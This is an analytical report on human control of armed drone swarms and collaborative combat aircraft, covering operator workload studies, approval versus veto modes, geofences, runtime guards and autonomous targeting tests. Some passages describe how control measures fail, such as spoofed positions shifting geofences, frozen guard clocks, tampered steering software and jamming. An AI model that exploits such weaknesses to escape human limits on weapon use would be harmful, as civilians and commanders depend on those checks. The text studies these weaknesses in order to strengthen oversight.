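DARPA's OFFSET program held the last of its six field experiments in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), the two teams together operated more than 300 vehicles. Taranta and colleagues, from the Northrop Grumman team, report that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

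The Raytheon team studied its operators in more detail in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), which used data from two "swarm commanders" over 12 shifts. Eight shifts took place in the mock town. Because of rain, the other four took place in a hotel conference room with only virtual vehicles. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset showing a three-dimensional model of the town, with the vehicles as icons. A program called the dispatcher could choose vehicles for each tactic according to their equipment and distance. One tactic was meant to send out nearly 60 vehicles.

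The commanders rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room, and software converted these readings into a workload score every five seconds. Adams and colleagues counted a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Only 377 of 12,181 scores, about 3%, reached that level, and the team answers "Yes!" to the question in its paper's title.

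The overload came in bursts. On the day DARPA hosted distinguished visitors, the commander had to launch everything at once and keep as many vehicles moving as possible. During the 35 minutes the visitors watched, 16% of the scores were in overload, partly because the commander was manually clearing traffic jams that the vehicles would normally have had time to sort out themselves.

The longest continuous overload lasted just over four minutes and came the next day, when the radio network kept failing while the commander was trying to give orders to 30 virtual vehicles. On the shift with the largest fleet, when 110 vehicles were sent out, the one commander whose workload was measured was never overloaded, though a second commander shared the work. Faults in the system seem to have added more to these operators' workload than the number of vehicles did.

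The commanders' comments support this. One felt "red lined" when the dispatcher couldn't be trusted to choose vehicles and the commander had to pick them out individually. The dispatcher had mixed real drones with virtual ones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. At another point, the commander kept giving orders while the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, and described this as "flying blind".

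The 3% is a rough figure. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. They had also trained the scoring software on people supervising a single simulated aircraft. Stress probably pushed some scores too high. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had spent four years on the project, so a newly trained soldier might do much worse.

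The figure of "a hundred robots" also needs qualifying. On the visitors' day, one commander sent out 103 different vehicles, some of them virtual, during a two-hour shift. They were probably not all active at once, since the real aircraft had batteries that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

The most important omission was target identification. Printed square tags, similar to QR codes, stood in for fighters, civilians, explosives and high-value targets. A vehicle read the tag and looked up its meaning in a table, so nobody had to decide whether a pickup carrying two soldiers was a military vehicle. The commanders had no live video because in earlier trials the pictures were too poor and the radio capacity too limited for video to be much use. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would increase the workload, and that less reliable recognition might too.

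OFFSET is good evidence that one trained person can assign work to about a hundred robots, but it provides almost no evidence that one person can judge the attacks a hundred armed robots might propose.

### What the operator can notice

An interface has to hide most of the detail to make a large group manageable. The survey *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a virtual-reality interface in which the operator changes the priority of different areas and the robots spread out accordingly. In other designs, the operator uses a sketch or gesture to show the shape the robots should form. These methods are efficient for directing a group, but they don't help the operator examine a specific object, such as a truck.

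*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews research on human-swarm teams, mainly for disaster response. Software filters, merges, scores and ranks information before it reaches operators, so the display's design affects what they can notice and care about. Longo concludes that a human in the loop is not enough unless people can understand and contest what the system does. Perkins found a similar trade-off in experiments. Commanding robots as groups is necessary for a very high fan-out, but it reduces what the operator can see of each robot and how well they can direct it.

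Group size also changes during a mission as drones are lost or reinforcements arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate the workload.

When the swarm shrank by two drones, people tended to find the clip at least as demanding as when the size had stayed the same, as if the earlier effort hadn't worn off. When it grew by two, they tended to find the clip no harder or slightly easier. This effect on workload disappeared when the size changed by eight or more, but accuracy fell after large increases and rose after large decreases. An operator may therefore be most likely to miss something just after many drones join the swarm.

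Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could easily flag a missing drone. Real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. The experiment measures how well people keep track of many moving objects, which is only part of the job.

### Approving attacks, vetoing them or approving a plan

Designers can give the operator a say over attacks in three main ways:

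| Mode | If the operator does nothing | What the operator can know when deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each attack | No attack | The target and its surroundings, as far as the sensors show them |
| Veto | The attack goes ahead | The same, but only what the operator can check before time runs out |
| Approve a plan | No mission; once the plan is approved, the group attacks whatever fits it | The goal, area, times and types of target, but often not the individual targets |

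The difference between approval and veto is greatest when the operator falls behind. In the earlier example of 40 proposals an hour, suppose one in 20 is wrong and the operator always spots a wrong one when given two minutes. Working without a break, the operator can judge 30 proposals an hour. If each attack needs approval, the other ten don't happen, and the group misses mostly good opportunities. If attacks proceed unless vetoed, all ten go ahead, and the group makes an average of one wrong attack every two hours.

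In that example, the operator has two minutes to veto. In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the aircraft armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. An operator who needed two minutes to judge an attack would never finish in time. If four proposals came up at once, the operator would have about seven seconds for each.

The veto saved the operators work, but they still failed to notice when something unexpected had gone wrong. The version with the veto accounts for the 36% fall in predicted fan-out. Cummings and Mitchell measured how long the aircraft waited but not whether the operators vetoed the right attacks.

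When an operator doesn't veto an attack, we also learn little about what they thought. They may have agreed with the attack, been looking at another one or not seen the message. Letting attacks proceed unless the operator vetoes them can make sense where delay is the greater danger, for example against drones about to hit a ship, but is much harder to justify when the targets are trucks on a bridge that civilians also use.

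Approval leaves a clearer record, but an operator who approves 40 attacks out of 40 may have checked them all carefully or just pressed the button. To find out which, someone has to include proposals known to be wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses this method with people from the US Military Academy and members of the public. Participants decide whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, before and after seeing a recommendation. The recommendation comes from either an AI or a human analyst, with high or low confidence, and is sometimes wrong. Researchers can then count how often participants change a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice. Armies could test operators of armed drone groups the same way during training.

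Approving a plan gives the operator the most time. Before the bridge mission, the operator could spend half an hour on the plan and ask what "using the bridge" means. But nobody can know then that a cyclist will ride beside a truck at 04:20.

*HECTOR* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) shows how much one approval can cover. The operator approves teams and their tasks, and can later add or cancel missions, change deadlines and priorities, or move robots between missions. In one simulation, 80 robots completed 30 tasks that contained 450 subtasks. One person can manage 30 approvals but might not manage 450. However, the system is designed for cases where the number and location of the subtasks are unknown when the operator sets the mission. This is sensible in a search for survivors, but if the drones are armed, each unknown subtask could be an attack.

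How much this matters depends on the target. Approving a plan to destroy a radar at known coordinates is close to approving the attack itself, provided that nobody has moved in nearby. Under a plan to stop military vehicles, the drones find their targets after the plan is approved, so the operator has to rely on limits set in advance.

Operators also need a way to change a plan. The OFFSET commanders found that running a prepared plan took little effort, but one said that anxiety was high at the start because a single wrong signal could have very bad consequences. The interface had no real way to amend the plan when new threats appeared, so the commanders reacted by issuing separate tactics, which tended to raise their workload.

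### Does one-to-many control save people?

There is a strong military case for having one operator direct many drones. In RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), guest author Richard Drake notes that some older drones need 150 to 200 people each, counting maintenance, piloting and targeting crews. Training one operator for a traditional remotely piloted weapon takes three to four weeks, which becomes a serious burden across thousands of drones, and frequent software updates require further training. A small team directing many drones can also work from a protected position and emit fewer radio signals for the enemy to detect.

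Jamming strengthens the case for group control in one respect, because a pilot who steers a drone by hand needs a continuous link, while a group controller can work from an occasional short message. But an operator who approves attacks needs a link good enough to show the target. If jamming cuts that link, a group that requires approval for each attack stops attacking, while a group that requires only the absence of a veto keeps attacking unless its designers have made it check that the operator could have objected.

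Drake presents one-to-many control as a way around the limits of human attention. It frees the operator from steering, and some of that time can go into judging targets. But Drake also expects the operator to authorise attacks, and having software fly the drones doesn't reduce that work. If 40 pilots each carry out one attack in an hour, every target has a person watching it. A single operator handling the same 40 attacks would have at most 90 seconds for each target. A fighter pilot directing uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit would have less, because the pilot also has to fly.

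The saving can still be large, since two operators instead of 40 could give each of the 40 attacks two minutes. But they would need other people to support them. At Fort Campbell, members of the Raytheon team changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, ran the dispatcher and passed on messages. Some of these jobs existed only because it was an experiment, but someone will also have to change batteries in a war.

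It therefore makes more sense to set the number of operators by how many attacks they will have to judge than by how many drones they control. If a commander wants each attack to get two minutes of attention, the controller could send each operator at most 21 proposals an hour and hold back the rest. This would mean missing some opportunities, and in a hard fight there would be strong pressure to raise the limit.

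## Limits set in advance: target lists, kill boxes and geofences

An operator who approves a whole plan, or loses the link halfway through a mission, has to rely on *pre-set limits*, which humans fix before the drones take off. These restrict the place, the time, the type of target or the number of attacks. The bridge order sets the first three.

### What commanders can fix beforehand

A *target list* contains particular objects that a commander has approved for attack, such as a radar on a certain hill. A *target set* is a group of related targets, such as all the radars in one air-defence network. Approving a *target type*, such as tanks or army trucks, is much looser because it covers any that turn up in the area. Armed forces also keep *no-strike lists* of places such as hospitals, but these lists can't protect moving objects such as a passing ambulance.

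In US doctrine, a *kill box* is a block of space in which aircraft may attack ground targets without coordinating each attack with the commander who set up the box. It speeds up attacks while keeping aircraft and artillery out of each other's way. Pilots must still identify what they attack and follow their rules of engagement, because being inside the box doesn't by itself make something a target. If a group controller replaces the pilots, the box still determines where attacks may happen, but a trained person may no longer look at the target before each attack.

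A *geofence* is a boundary in software that a drone must not cross. Autopilots such as ArduPilot and PX4 compare the drone's position with the boundary and can make the drone hover, turn back or land. The check depends on an accurate estimate of the drone's position. If an enemy uses false satellite signals to shift that estimate by 300 metres, the fence in effect moves 300 metres. A fence around the drones also doesn't stop a missile that one of them fires across it, so the group may need a separate check on the target's position.

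An order with a time window has to specify what happens to attacks already under way when the window closes. A drone that sets off towards a truck at 05:59 may not reach it until 06:01, and the bridge order doesn't settle whether the drone may still attack.

A central controller can easily enforce a cap on the number of attacks because it only has to count them. In a decentralized group, the drones have to share the count. Suppose the cap is two, and jamming splits the group into halves with two armed drones each. Each half could then carry out two attacks, four in total. Designers can prevent this by assigning the two permissions to particular drones before launch, but the group then loses a permission if the enemy shoots down one of those drones.

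Recall conditions end the mission early, for instance when batteries run low, too many civilians appear or the operator has been out of contact for five minutes. Drones can check these conditions themselves, so recall still works when jamming would block an order to return.

### A guard that can overrule the planner

A planner can break a limit even when that limit is written into it. The small behaviour tree described earlier could attack after its own deadline because one step had failed. Engineers can therefore add *runtime assurance*, a separate, simpler guard that checks each command just before a vehicle carries it out and blocks any that would break a limit. Borghoff and colleagues cite the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller protects a complex one, as a forerunner.

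At the bridge, the guard would check that the target is inside the area, the time is right, the group has attacks left and the target is a military vehicle. The first three checks take a few lines of code, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a learned policy. The last check relies on the image software's label, which the guard can't verify.

The guard can also be hardware. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) describes a board of analogue circuits that sits between each vehicle's flight controller and its motors. Any one circuit can block or reduce a command, for example if the vehicle is tilting too far or is too close to an obstacle. One circuit makes the vehicle land or shut down if it stops receiving a radio tone. An intruder who takes over the software can't reprogram these circuits, although an enemy could presumably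 force the vehicle to land or shut down by jamming the tone.

Borghoff and colleagues tested the logic of this design in their simulated coastal defence, using a program in place of the board. In one test, they tampered with a drone's steering software so that the drone flew towards a building. When that software was also supposed to apply the guard's veto, it failed to, and the drone hit the building at almost 5 metres per second in all ten runs. When a separate gate applied the veto, the drone stopped about 6 metres short in all ten. The guard was the same in both cases, so the difference came from where the veto took effect.

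The guard had to act early because the drone needed about 4 metres to stop from 5 metres per second. At 20 metres per second, with equally hard braking, it would need about 16 times that distance, or more than 60 metres. A geofence for fast drones therefore has to take effect well inside the line the commander drew.

Time limits were also easy to undermine. The guard normally flagged a sensor about five seconds after it stopped sending data. When the guard's clock was frozen at a plausible time, it flagged no such sensors in ten runs and kept using the last reading. At the bridge, a clock frozen at 05:50 would never reach the deadline. Borghoff and colleagues recommend giving the guard its own tamper-resistant timer.

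Human approvals expired too, after 15 seconds, and so did evidence of a threat if the camera could no longer confirm it. The system launched an interception in all 20 runs when the human's decision came 10 seconds after the first confirmation, but launched none when it came after 20 seconds, because the evidence was out of date. Expiry prevents an old approval from authorising an attack after the scene has changed, but it also limits how long the operator can deliberate.

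An approval could also set off more than the human intended. While the approval lasted, the system could reissue the mission each time the camera confirmed the intruder. An early version treated each reissue as a new mission and gave it to whichever drone was nearest. Both drones chased the same intruder and collided. The guard had only one forward-facing distance sensor and missed the other drone. Borghoff and colleagues fixed the problem by assigning each target only once. A cap on attacks could fail in the same way if the software counted the wrong thing.

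The simulated board ran on the same computer as everything else, so the tests can't show that real hardware would survive a takeover of the whole system. A more basic problem for armed drones is that the guards checked distance, tilt, battery and altitude, but not what the drone was going to attack. A drone that destroys its target by flying into it would need its distance guard switched off for the final approach. When the researchers fed the system forged readings of a nonexistent intruder, it confirmed the threat in every run, and only a human refusal prevented a mission.

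### Order, priority and error inside the fence

Suppose the guard works perfectly, 12 army vehicles are inside the marked area, and each of the four armed drones can attack one of them. The limits allow all 11,880 possible sequences of four targets (12 × 11 × 10 × 9). One sequence starts with the truck at the front and blocks the road, while another destroys four vehicles at the back that were already turning round. The controller chooses between sequences using target values and weights, so the fence does not affect which vehicles it picks first.

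A commander could add rules, such as attacking the leading vehicle first or keeping one drone back. But more detailed rules are more likely to be wrong when the situation changes. If the column turns towards the ford, the limits allow attacks there because the ford lies inside the line, even if nobody considered the ford when drawing the map. The problem is worse on longer missions, and at sea the limits can be out of date long before a vessel returns.

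Limits also don't prevent the software from misidentifying vehicles. Suppose 60 civilian vehicles cross the area during the two hours, and the image software mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones. The expected number of errors is 60 × 0.01, or 0.6, even if the geofence works perfectly. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or about 45%. If the software also correctly recognises three army trucks, it will label 3.6 vehicles as military on average, of which 0.6, or one in six, will be civilian. An operator who heard only that the software was right about 99% of civilian vehicles would probably not expect so large a share.

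A human check or a lack of armed drones can prevent a wrong label from leading to a wrong attack. But the calculation is still useful for comparing limits. If the commander picks a different two hours in which only ten civilian vehicles cross, the expected number of errors falls to 0.1. With a cap of one attack, the group can attack at most one civilian vehicle, whatever the error rate. Making the fence more reliable changes neither the expected number of errors nor the maximum number of civilian vehicles attacked.

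### The Swedish test

In a test in Sweden in January 2026, a drone's software chose a target within limits set by humans. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported for TechRadar that the drone relied on a map drawn by humans. A Ukrainian retelling of that article, InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), adds that the drone detected several objects on a test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. Humans had set the parameters and pressed a button to start. A pilot had a working link to the drone throughout but didn't intervene.

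The software company Scaleout's own account, *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), probably describes the same test, an "arctic strike demonstration" at Karlskoga. It doesn't mention the map or a weapon release. It calls the drone an Airolit S1, while InternetUA calls it ALMA, but Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* places its ALMA demonstration at arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors' Winter Demo 2026, which InternetUA also locates in Karlskoga. The first-hand account therefore supports the claim that software chose the target, but the claim that a human drew the map depends on Amir's report.

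According to Scaleout, the drone's software detected and classified objects, estimated their positions and gave each a weighted score. The drone then pursued the highest-scoring object. If the camera lost sight of the target, the drone flew to the last known position and looked again. If a higher-scoring object came into view, the drone could switch to it without human approval. Humans could configure the scoring before the mission, but the ranking changed continuously in flight.

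The software's method of estimating positions could weaken a geofence. It calculated distance by comparing an object's size in the picture with the known size of that type of object. If it mistook a 6-metre van for a 12-metre missile launcher, it would place the van twice as far away as it really was, possibly on the other side of a boundary. One wrong label could therefore defeat the checks on both target type and location.

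Scaleout reports that the estimates usually ended up within one or two metres of the target, but doesn't give the number of flights or the rate of wrong identifications. The test used a single drone, so it demonstrates engagement autonomy rather than control of a group. It also took place on a test range, where the drone presumably didn't have to distinguish army trucks from civilian traffic.

According to InternetUA, the Israeli Harpy has been able to find and attack radars by itself since the 1990s, even when nobody knew their locations at launch. But a transmitting radar gives a fairly distinctive signal, so "radar transmitter" is a much tighter limit than "military vehicle", which depends on a camera and on how someone defines the category.

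### Can a commander answer for terms fixed beforehand?

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting the duration, area and scale of use, and allowing use only in certain situations, such as where no civilians are present. A 2026 text from a UN expert group also deals with parameters that humans authorise in advance.

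The ICRC's limits would probably rule out the pickup at the bridge as a target, because it is military only while soldiers are using it. The misidentification arithmetic particularly supports keeping these weapons away from civilians, since that reduces errors even if the software doesn't improve. But the ICRC doesn't consider such limits enough on their own, and also calls for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, as Devitt (2023) explains in *Meaningful Human Command*. A group of drones can't meet that requirement while it is jammed.

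Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, asks whether a human can still be responsible when events are too fast, too slow or too far away to supervise. Devitt proposes an *advance control directive*, a document in which a commander authorises what a system may do later and accepts responsibility for it. Devitt bases this on the advance care directive, which lets patients state which treatments, such as tube feeding, they would want or refuse if they later become unable to decide.

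Besides signing, the commander must understand the likely consequences, have enough experience with the system to judge them, and be free to refuse. A commander who received only information chosen to secure approval would not be fully responsible. Devitt suggests slowing down fast systems in simulation so commanders can work through each decision, and speeding up slow ones so long uneventful periods don't dull their attention. For swarms, Devitt also proposes extensive simulated testing beforehand.

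The directive would also cover what the system must not do and when doing nothing would be wrong. Devitt gives the example of an uncrewed vessel that finds a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard. Helping them might reveal the vessel's position, so the commander needs to have considered beforehand whether it should help.

One objection to setting limits in advance is that nobody can foresee the cases that matter, and Devitt concedes much of it. Medical directives often fail to improve important outcomes because illnesses develop in ways that patients and doctors didn't discuss, and war is hardly more predictable. Devitt also argues that commanders and autonomous systems should be adaptable, citing the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan nearly led British forces to disaster.

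Devitt replies that autonomous systems, unlike people, can be restricted to a small set of functions and can't change their minds about the agreement. That makes their behaviour easier to answer for, but it would be a drawback in a case like Goose Green, because a system that can't depart from its directive can't adapt when the directive is wrong. Another weakness of the medical comparison is that patients accept risks to their own bodies, while a commander at the bridge would be accepting risks on behalf of the people in the queue.

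The objection doesn't defeat the proposal, because a commander can set a default for unforeseen cases without listing them. The directive could, for example, forbid any attack it doesn't clearly cover. Medicine has no equally safe default, since withholding treatment can kill the patient. Holding fire may also get people killed if vehicles get across and attack friendly troops, but the commander can weigh that risk beforehand.

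This default works only if the software can detect that a case isn't covered. It might hold fire at a pontoon bridge that isn't on the map, but not when it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, because it then treats the case as covered. For errors like that, the directive needs to cap the number of attacks and restrict them to a time and place with few civilians. It should also state the measured error rate and the expected traffic, so that the commander at the bridge would have to decide whether to authorise unsupervised attacks knowing that there was a 45% chance of misidentifying at least one civilian vehicle.

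## Collaborative combat aircraft

The US Air Force plans to have fighter pilots direct *collaborative combat aircraft* (CCAs), uncrewed jets built to fight alongside crewed fighters. These pilots are already busy flying, and one who can manage only a few taps on a tablet has to leave the rest to software.

### The programme in December 2026

In February 2026, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, promised a decision by the end of the year. FlightGlobal (2026) expected it to cover both the aircraft and the software that carries out its missions. The Air Force chose the aircraft early but postponed the main software choice.

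On 17 June the Air Force ordered both competing designs into production: General Atomics' YFQ-42A (Vengeance) and Anduril's YFQ-44A (Fury). The Y marks a prototype, so the production versions are the FQ-42A and FQ-44A. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, the two companies will build at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The exact price is secret, but Helfrich put it at no more than a third of an F-35's, or less than about $30 million each. Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* that the first Fury built in Ohio had left the production line by the end of July.

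The Air Force eventually wants about 1,000 CCAs of various types. For 2027, the Pentagon has requested nearly $1 billion to buy them. *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that it has also requested about $1.4 billion for development. Nine companies have early contracts for a second generation. Up to six of those designs could go forward, and the concept phase could end by May 2027, according to Novelly's *Up to six designs could move ahead* (2026).

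Each aircraft runs two kinds of software. *Flight autonomy* handles basic or preplanned operations such as taking off, following a flight path and landing. *Mission autonomy* takes a basic direction from a pilot and determines the more complex actions needed to carry it out. The Air Force uses the second term even when the software directs only one aircraft. Mission-level autonomy over a group also requires dividing a job among several aircraft.

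Until June, the Air Force had named two suppliers of mission autonomy. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick flew on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's Hivemind on the YFQ-44A, both for the first time in February. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* reports that six companies now hold contracts, and that three, Collins, Shield AI and Anduril, have funding for the first of two six-month rounds. The Air Force plans to pick a primary supplier by summer 2027, but for six years it can buy licences from any of the six.

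This is possible because of the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned standard that all the mission software has to meet. It separates the software from the aircraft, so the Air Force can move one company's program to another company's jet without going back to the jet's maker. Programs that meet the standard can still make different decisions.

### One mission, from order to missile

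The Air Force intends to use CCAs first for air combat. For example, an F-22 pilot might direct two CCAs flying ahead to guard an area of airspace. Officials and companies have described parts of how such a mission would work.

According to FlightGlobal, the first mission software will receive tasks from pilots in crewed aircraft and send sensor data back to them. In a company-funded demonstration over Nevada in October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20, an older drone standing in for a CCA, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit*. Lockheed Martin claims in *Owning the Skies with Integrated Air Dominance* that its touchscreen lets one F-22 or F-35 pilot direct several drones to attack.

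Operators can also give the orders from the ground. General Atomics reported that Sidekick controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while a ground operator sent it various commands. The company said the aircraft carried them out "with high accuracy" but gave no figure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026).

The mission software turns the order into a route and a series of actions. Shield AI claims that Hivemind can steer around no-fly zones, respond to unexpected conditions and finish a mission without human help. When a pilot gives two CCAs a single order instead of telling each one where to go, a group controller has to divide the work between them. The published American missile shots each involved a single CCA, so they provide no evidence about how well software would divide the work.

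In a July 2026 missile test, according to Anduril, its Lattice software received a *track*, a record of a target's position and movement, and an operator then told the aircraft to attack. The target existed only as data, so the aircraft didn't have to find it. In combat, the pilot would depend on the sensors and software that produced the track and labelled it hostile.

Under the official rule given in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons", and only a human operator can decide to fire a weapon. In the same statement, General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

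The two remarks are compatible if the pilot picks a target and orders the shot, and the software then flies into range and chooses when to launch. But the "parameters" could be as narrow as one track for the next 60 seconds or as broad as any hostile aircraft in a marked area for 20 minutes. In the broader case, the pilot has set up something like a kill box, and the software picks the targets.

In its statement, the Air Force also promises that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times", but doesn't explain what the aircraft does if jamming cuts the connection. If the rule on weapons has no exceptions, a CCA that has lost contact can't start a new attack. It could still fly home, or keep watching and report later.

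The harder case is when the link fails after the pilot has approved an attack. A target jet flying at 300 metres per second covers 18 kilometres in a minute, and in that minute the pilot may have learned that it is friendly. As with the drones at the bridge, the software can either continue an attack that nobody can call off or abort it, which lets the enemy stop attacks by jamming the link. Either rule is defensible, but the pilot needs to know which one the software follows before giving the order.

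### Missile shots and other tests

In a more demanding Australian test on 8 December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, a CCA made by Boeing, shot down a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. The Australian air force led the test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*. The MQ-28 worked with two crewed aircraft, an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A, which carries a large radar and people who direct air battles. Boeing's announcement, carried in ASDNews' *Boeing, RAAF Achieve CCA Missile Fire from MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (2025), calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement". A company could use that phrase for anything from picking the target to flying the last few kilometres before launch, so the phrase alone doesn't show whether a human chose the target.

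Turkey's Kizilelma drone had fired two missiles shortly before, one of them at a physical target drone (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). Britain is at an earlier stage and recently unveiled a programme called Storm Fighter.

Both American aircraft have fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert. The YFQ-44A did so in July 2026, on the 10th according to an official photo caption, Healy's *Planes over water* (2026). The YFQ-42A followed in November, launching its missile from an internal bay, which helps keep an aircraft hard to see on radar. Both targets were digital. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the July missile was "tracking the target", while a spokesperson told Air Force Times, in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), that the missile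 was inert.

Earlier flights had checked how the aircraft handled with a missile attached and whether the operator's commands reached the weapon correctly. The shots usefully extended these engineering tests to a real launch. They don't show whether the software can tell an enemy fighter from an airliner, or what it does when two targets appear and the pilot is busy. One published shot per aircraft is also too few to estimate a failure rate.

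The programme has had at least one serious failure. In April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed in California shortly after take-off. General Atomics stopped test flights for about six weeks and resumed them with a software fix.

Both aircraft are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise this month. The exercise may better show how they work with the rest of the force, though the Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would release only "limited details" afterwards (*Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics*, 2026).

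### More discretion by software update

The Air Force buys mission software separately so that it can change it often. An official quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* wants to "iterate tactics and capabilities across the fleet" fast enough to stay ahead of the threat. An update to tactics can also change who decides what. Here are three imaginary versions of the software for the same aircraft:

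| Version | What the pilot approves | What the software chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An attack by one CCA on one track | The approach and the moment of launch |
| 2 | Two attacks, on any of four tracks | Also which two targets, and which CCA attacks each |
| 3 | Attacks on hostile aircraft in a marked area for 20 minutes | Also which aircraft count as hostile |

The jet, the missile and the tablet could be identical in all three versions, so inspecting the airframe would not reveal which one it was running. White's phrase about pilot-defined parameters fits every version. The rule that only a human decides to release a weapon permits the first and, on any ordinary reading, forbids the third. Whether it permits the second is arguable, because a human has approved two attacks but hasn't decided which aircraft to shoot down.

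A commander can also order wider rules of engagement for human pilots overnight, giving them more freedom to shoot from the same aircraft. Seen this way, a software update is just a new order, with the advantage that every aircraft receives exactly the same one. Updates can also take discretion away, or correct a dangerous fault across the fleet in days.

A software update for collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is comparable to an order that widens the rules of engagement if a commander asked for the change and knows what it does. The order is explicitly about discretion, so everyone who reads it can see what has changed. But an update meant to improve fuel use might alter which CCA moves towards an unidentified aircraft, and so which one ends up in a position to attack. Engineers could look for such side effects by running the old and new versions through the same simulated missions and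 listing every case where they choose differently. The officer who approves the update would then also be approving the listed changes.

The Air Force will pay suppliers the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs. Users' feedback and the software's performance in combat will help determine the amount. This is a sensible way to avoid buying bad software, but it could also reward suppliers for software that prompts pilots for fewer decisions, since a busy pilot may well prefer a wingman that interrupts less. Pilots may also mark down software that surprises them, so the net effect is uncertain.

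Interchangeable software could also let one company's program direct most of the fleet. Suppose the Air Force has 150 CCAs and any supplier's update has a 10% chance of containing a serious hidden fault. With one supplier, the chance that all 150 aircraft have a fault is 10%. With three suppliers running 50 aircraft each, and independent faults, that chance falls to 0.1%, but the chance that at least 50 are affected rises to 27%. The average number of faulty aircraft is 15 in both cases. Using several suppliers therefore makes the Air Force less likely to lose the use of the whole fleet at once, but makes partial failures more frequent.

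Differences between suppliers' software make a pilot's job harder. Suppose a pilot orders two CCAs to guard an area, and an unidentified aircraft stays just outside it. One supplier's software might hold position while another's flies closer for a better look. Both would be following the order, but the second could start a fight. *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (Forecast International, 2026) reports that the companies have shown they can pass control of an aircraft from one program to another in flight. A pilot who gave an order to the first program would then have to rely on the second to carry it out the same way.

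### Subordinate, weapon or extension of the fighter?

Official language supports three different ideas of what a CCA is. The first is that a CCA is an extra set of sensors and missile racks that flies separately from the crewed fighter. The Air Force repeatedly describes CCAs as extending the "reach, awareness and survivability" of crewed fighters. In its account of the July test, it also stresses that the aircraft carried out the operator's commands precisely, which fits this idea.

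Other statements make a CCA sound more like a subordinate. Helfrich calls the programme the first use of "human-machine teaming" in aviation, and Air Force Secretary Troy Meink calls mission autonomy the "cornerstone" of the concept. White's pilot-defined parameters resemble the limits a superior sets when delegating. But a CCA cannot question an order, refuse an unlawful one or answer for a mistake in the way a human wingman can, even if its software has a rule for rejecting certain commands.

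The evidence for calling a CCA a weapon is weaker. Wilsbach has spoken of putting the best autonomy into "our weapon systems", but air forces also use that term for crewed fighters. The rule that CCAs will not use weapons autonomously seems to treat the aircraft as something that carries weapons. The label still affects legal review, particularly if software rather than a pilot selects the targets.

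Whether "extension" is a fair description seems to depend more on the order than on the aircraft. In the July test, an operator chose a target and ordered a shot, much as a pilot does with a missile under the fighter's own wing, and the description fits that order. If the pilot tells two CCAs to guard an area and turns to something else, the software decides which contacts to approach, which aircraft to put at risk and when to ask for permission to fire. The pilot may still approve every missile launch, but by then the software has done much of what a human wingman would do and some of what a flight leader would do.

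## Drones that launch drones, and vessel groups on long missions

A pilot who tells two CCAs to guard an area is probably still flying nearby when they meet something unexpected. In other groups the human is much further away. A drone may carry smaller drones deep into enemy territory and release them, so an order passes through several programs before any weapon detonates. Uncrewed ships may work for days on an order that nobody has updated.

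### Carrier drones

Small attack drones are cheap but don't fly far. A *carrier drone*, or mothership, takes them most of the way.

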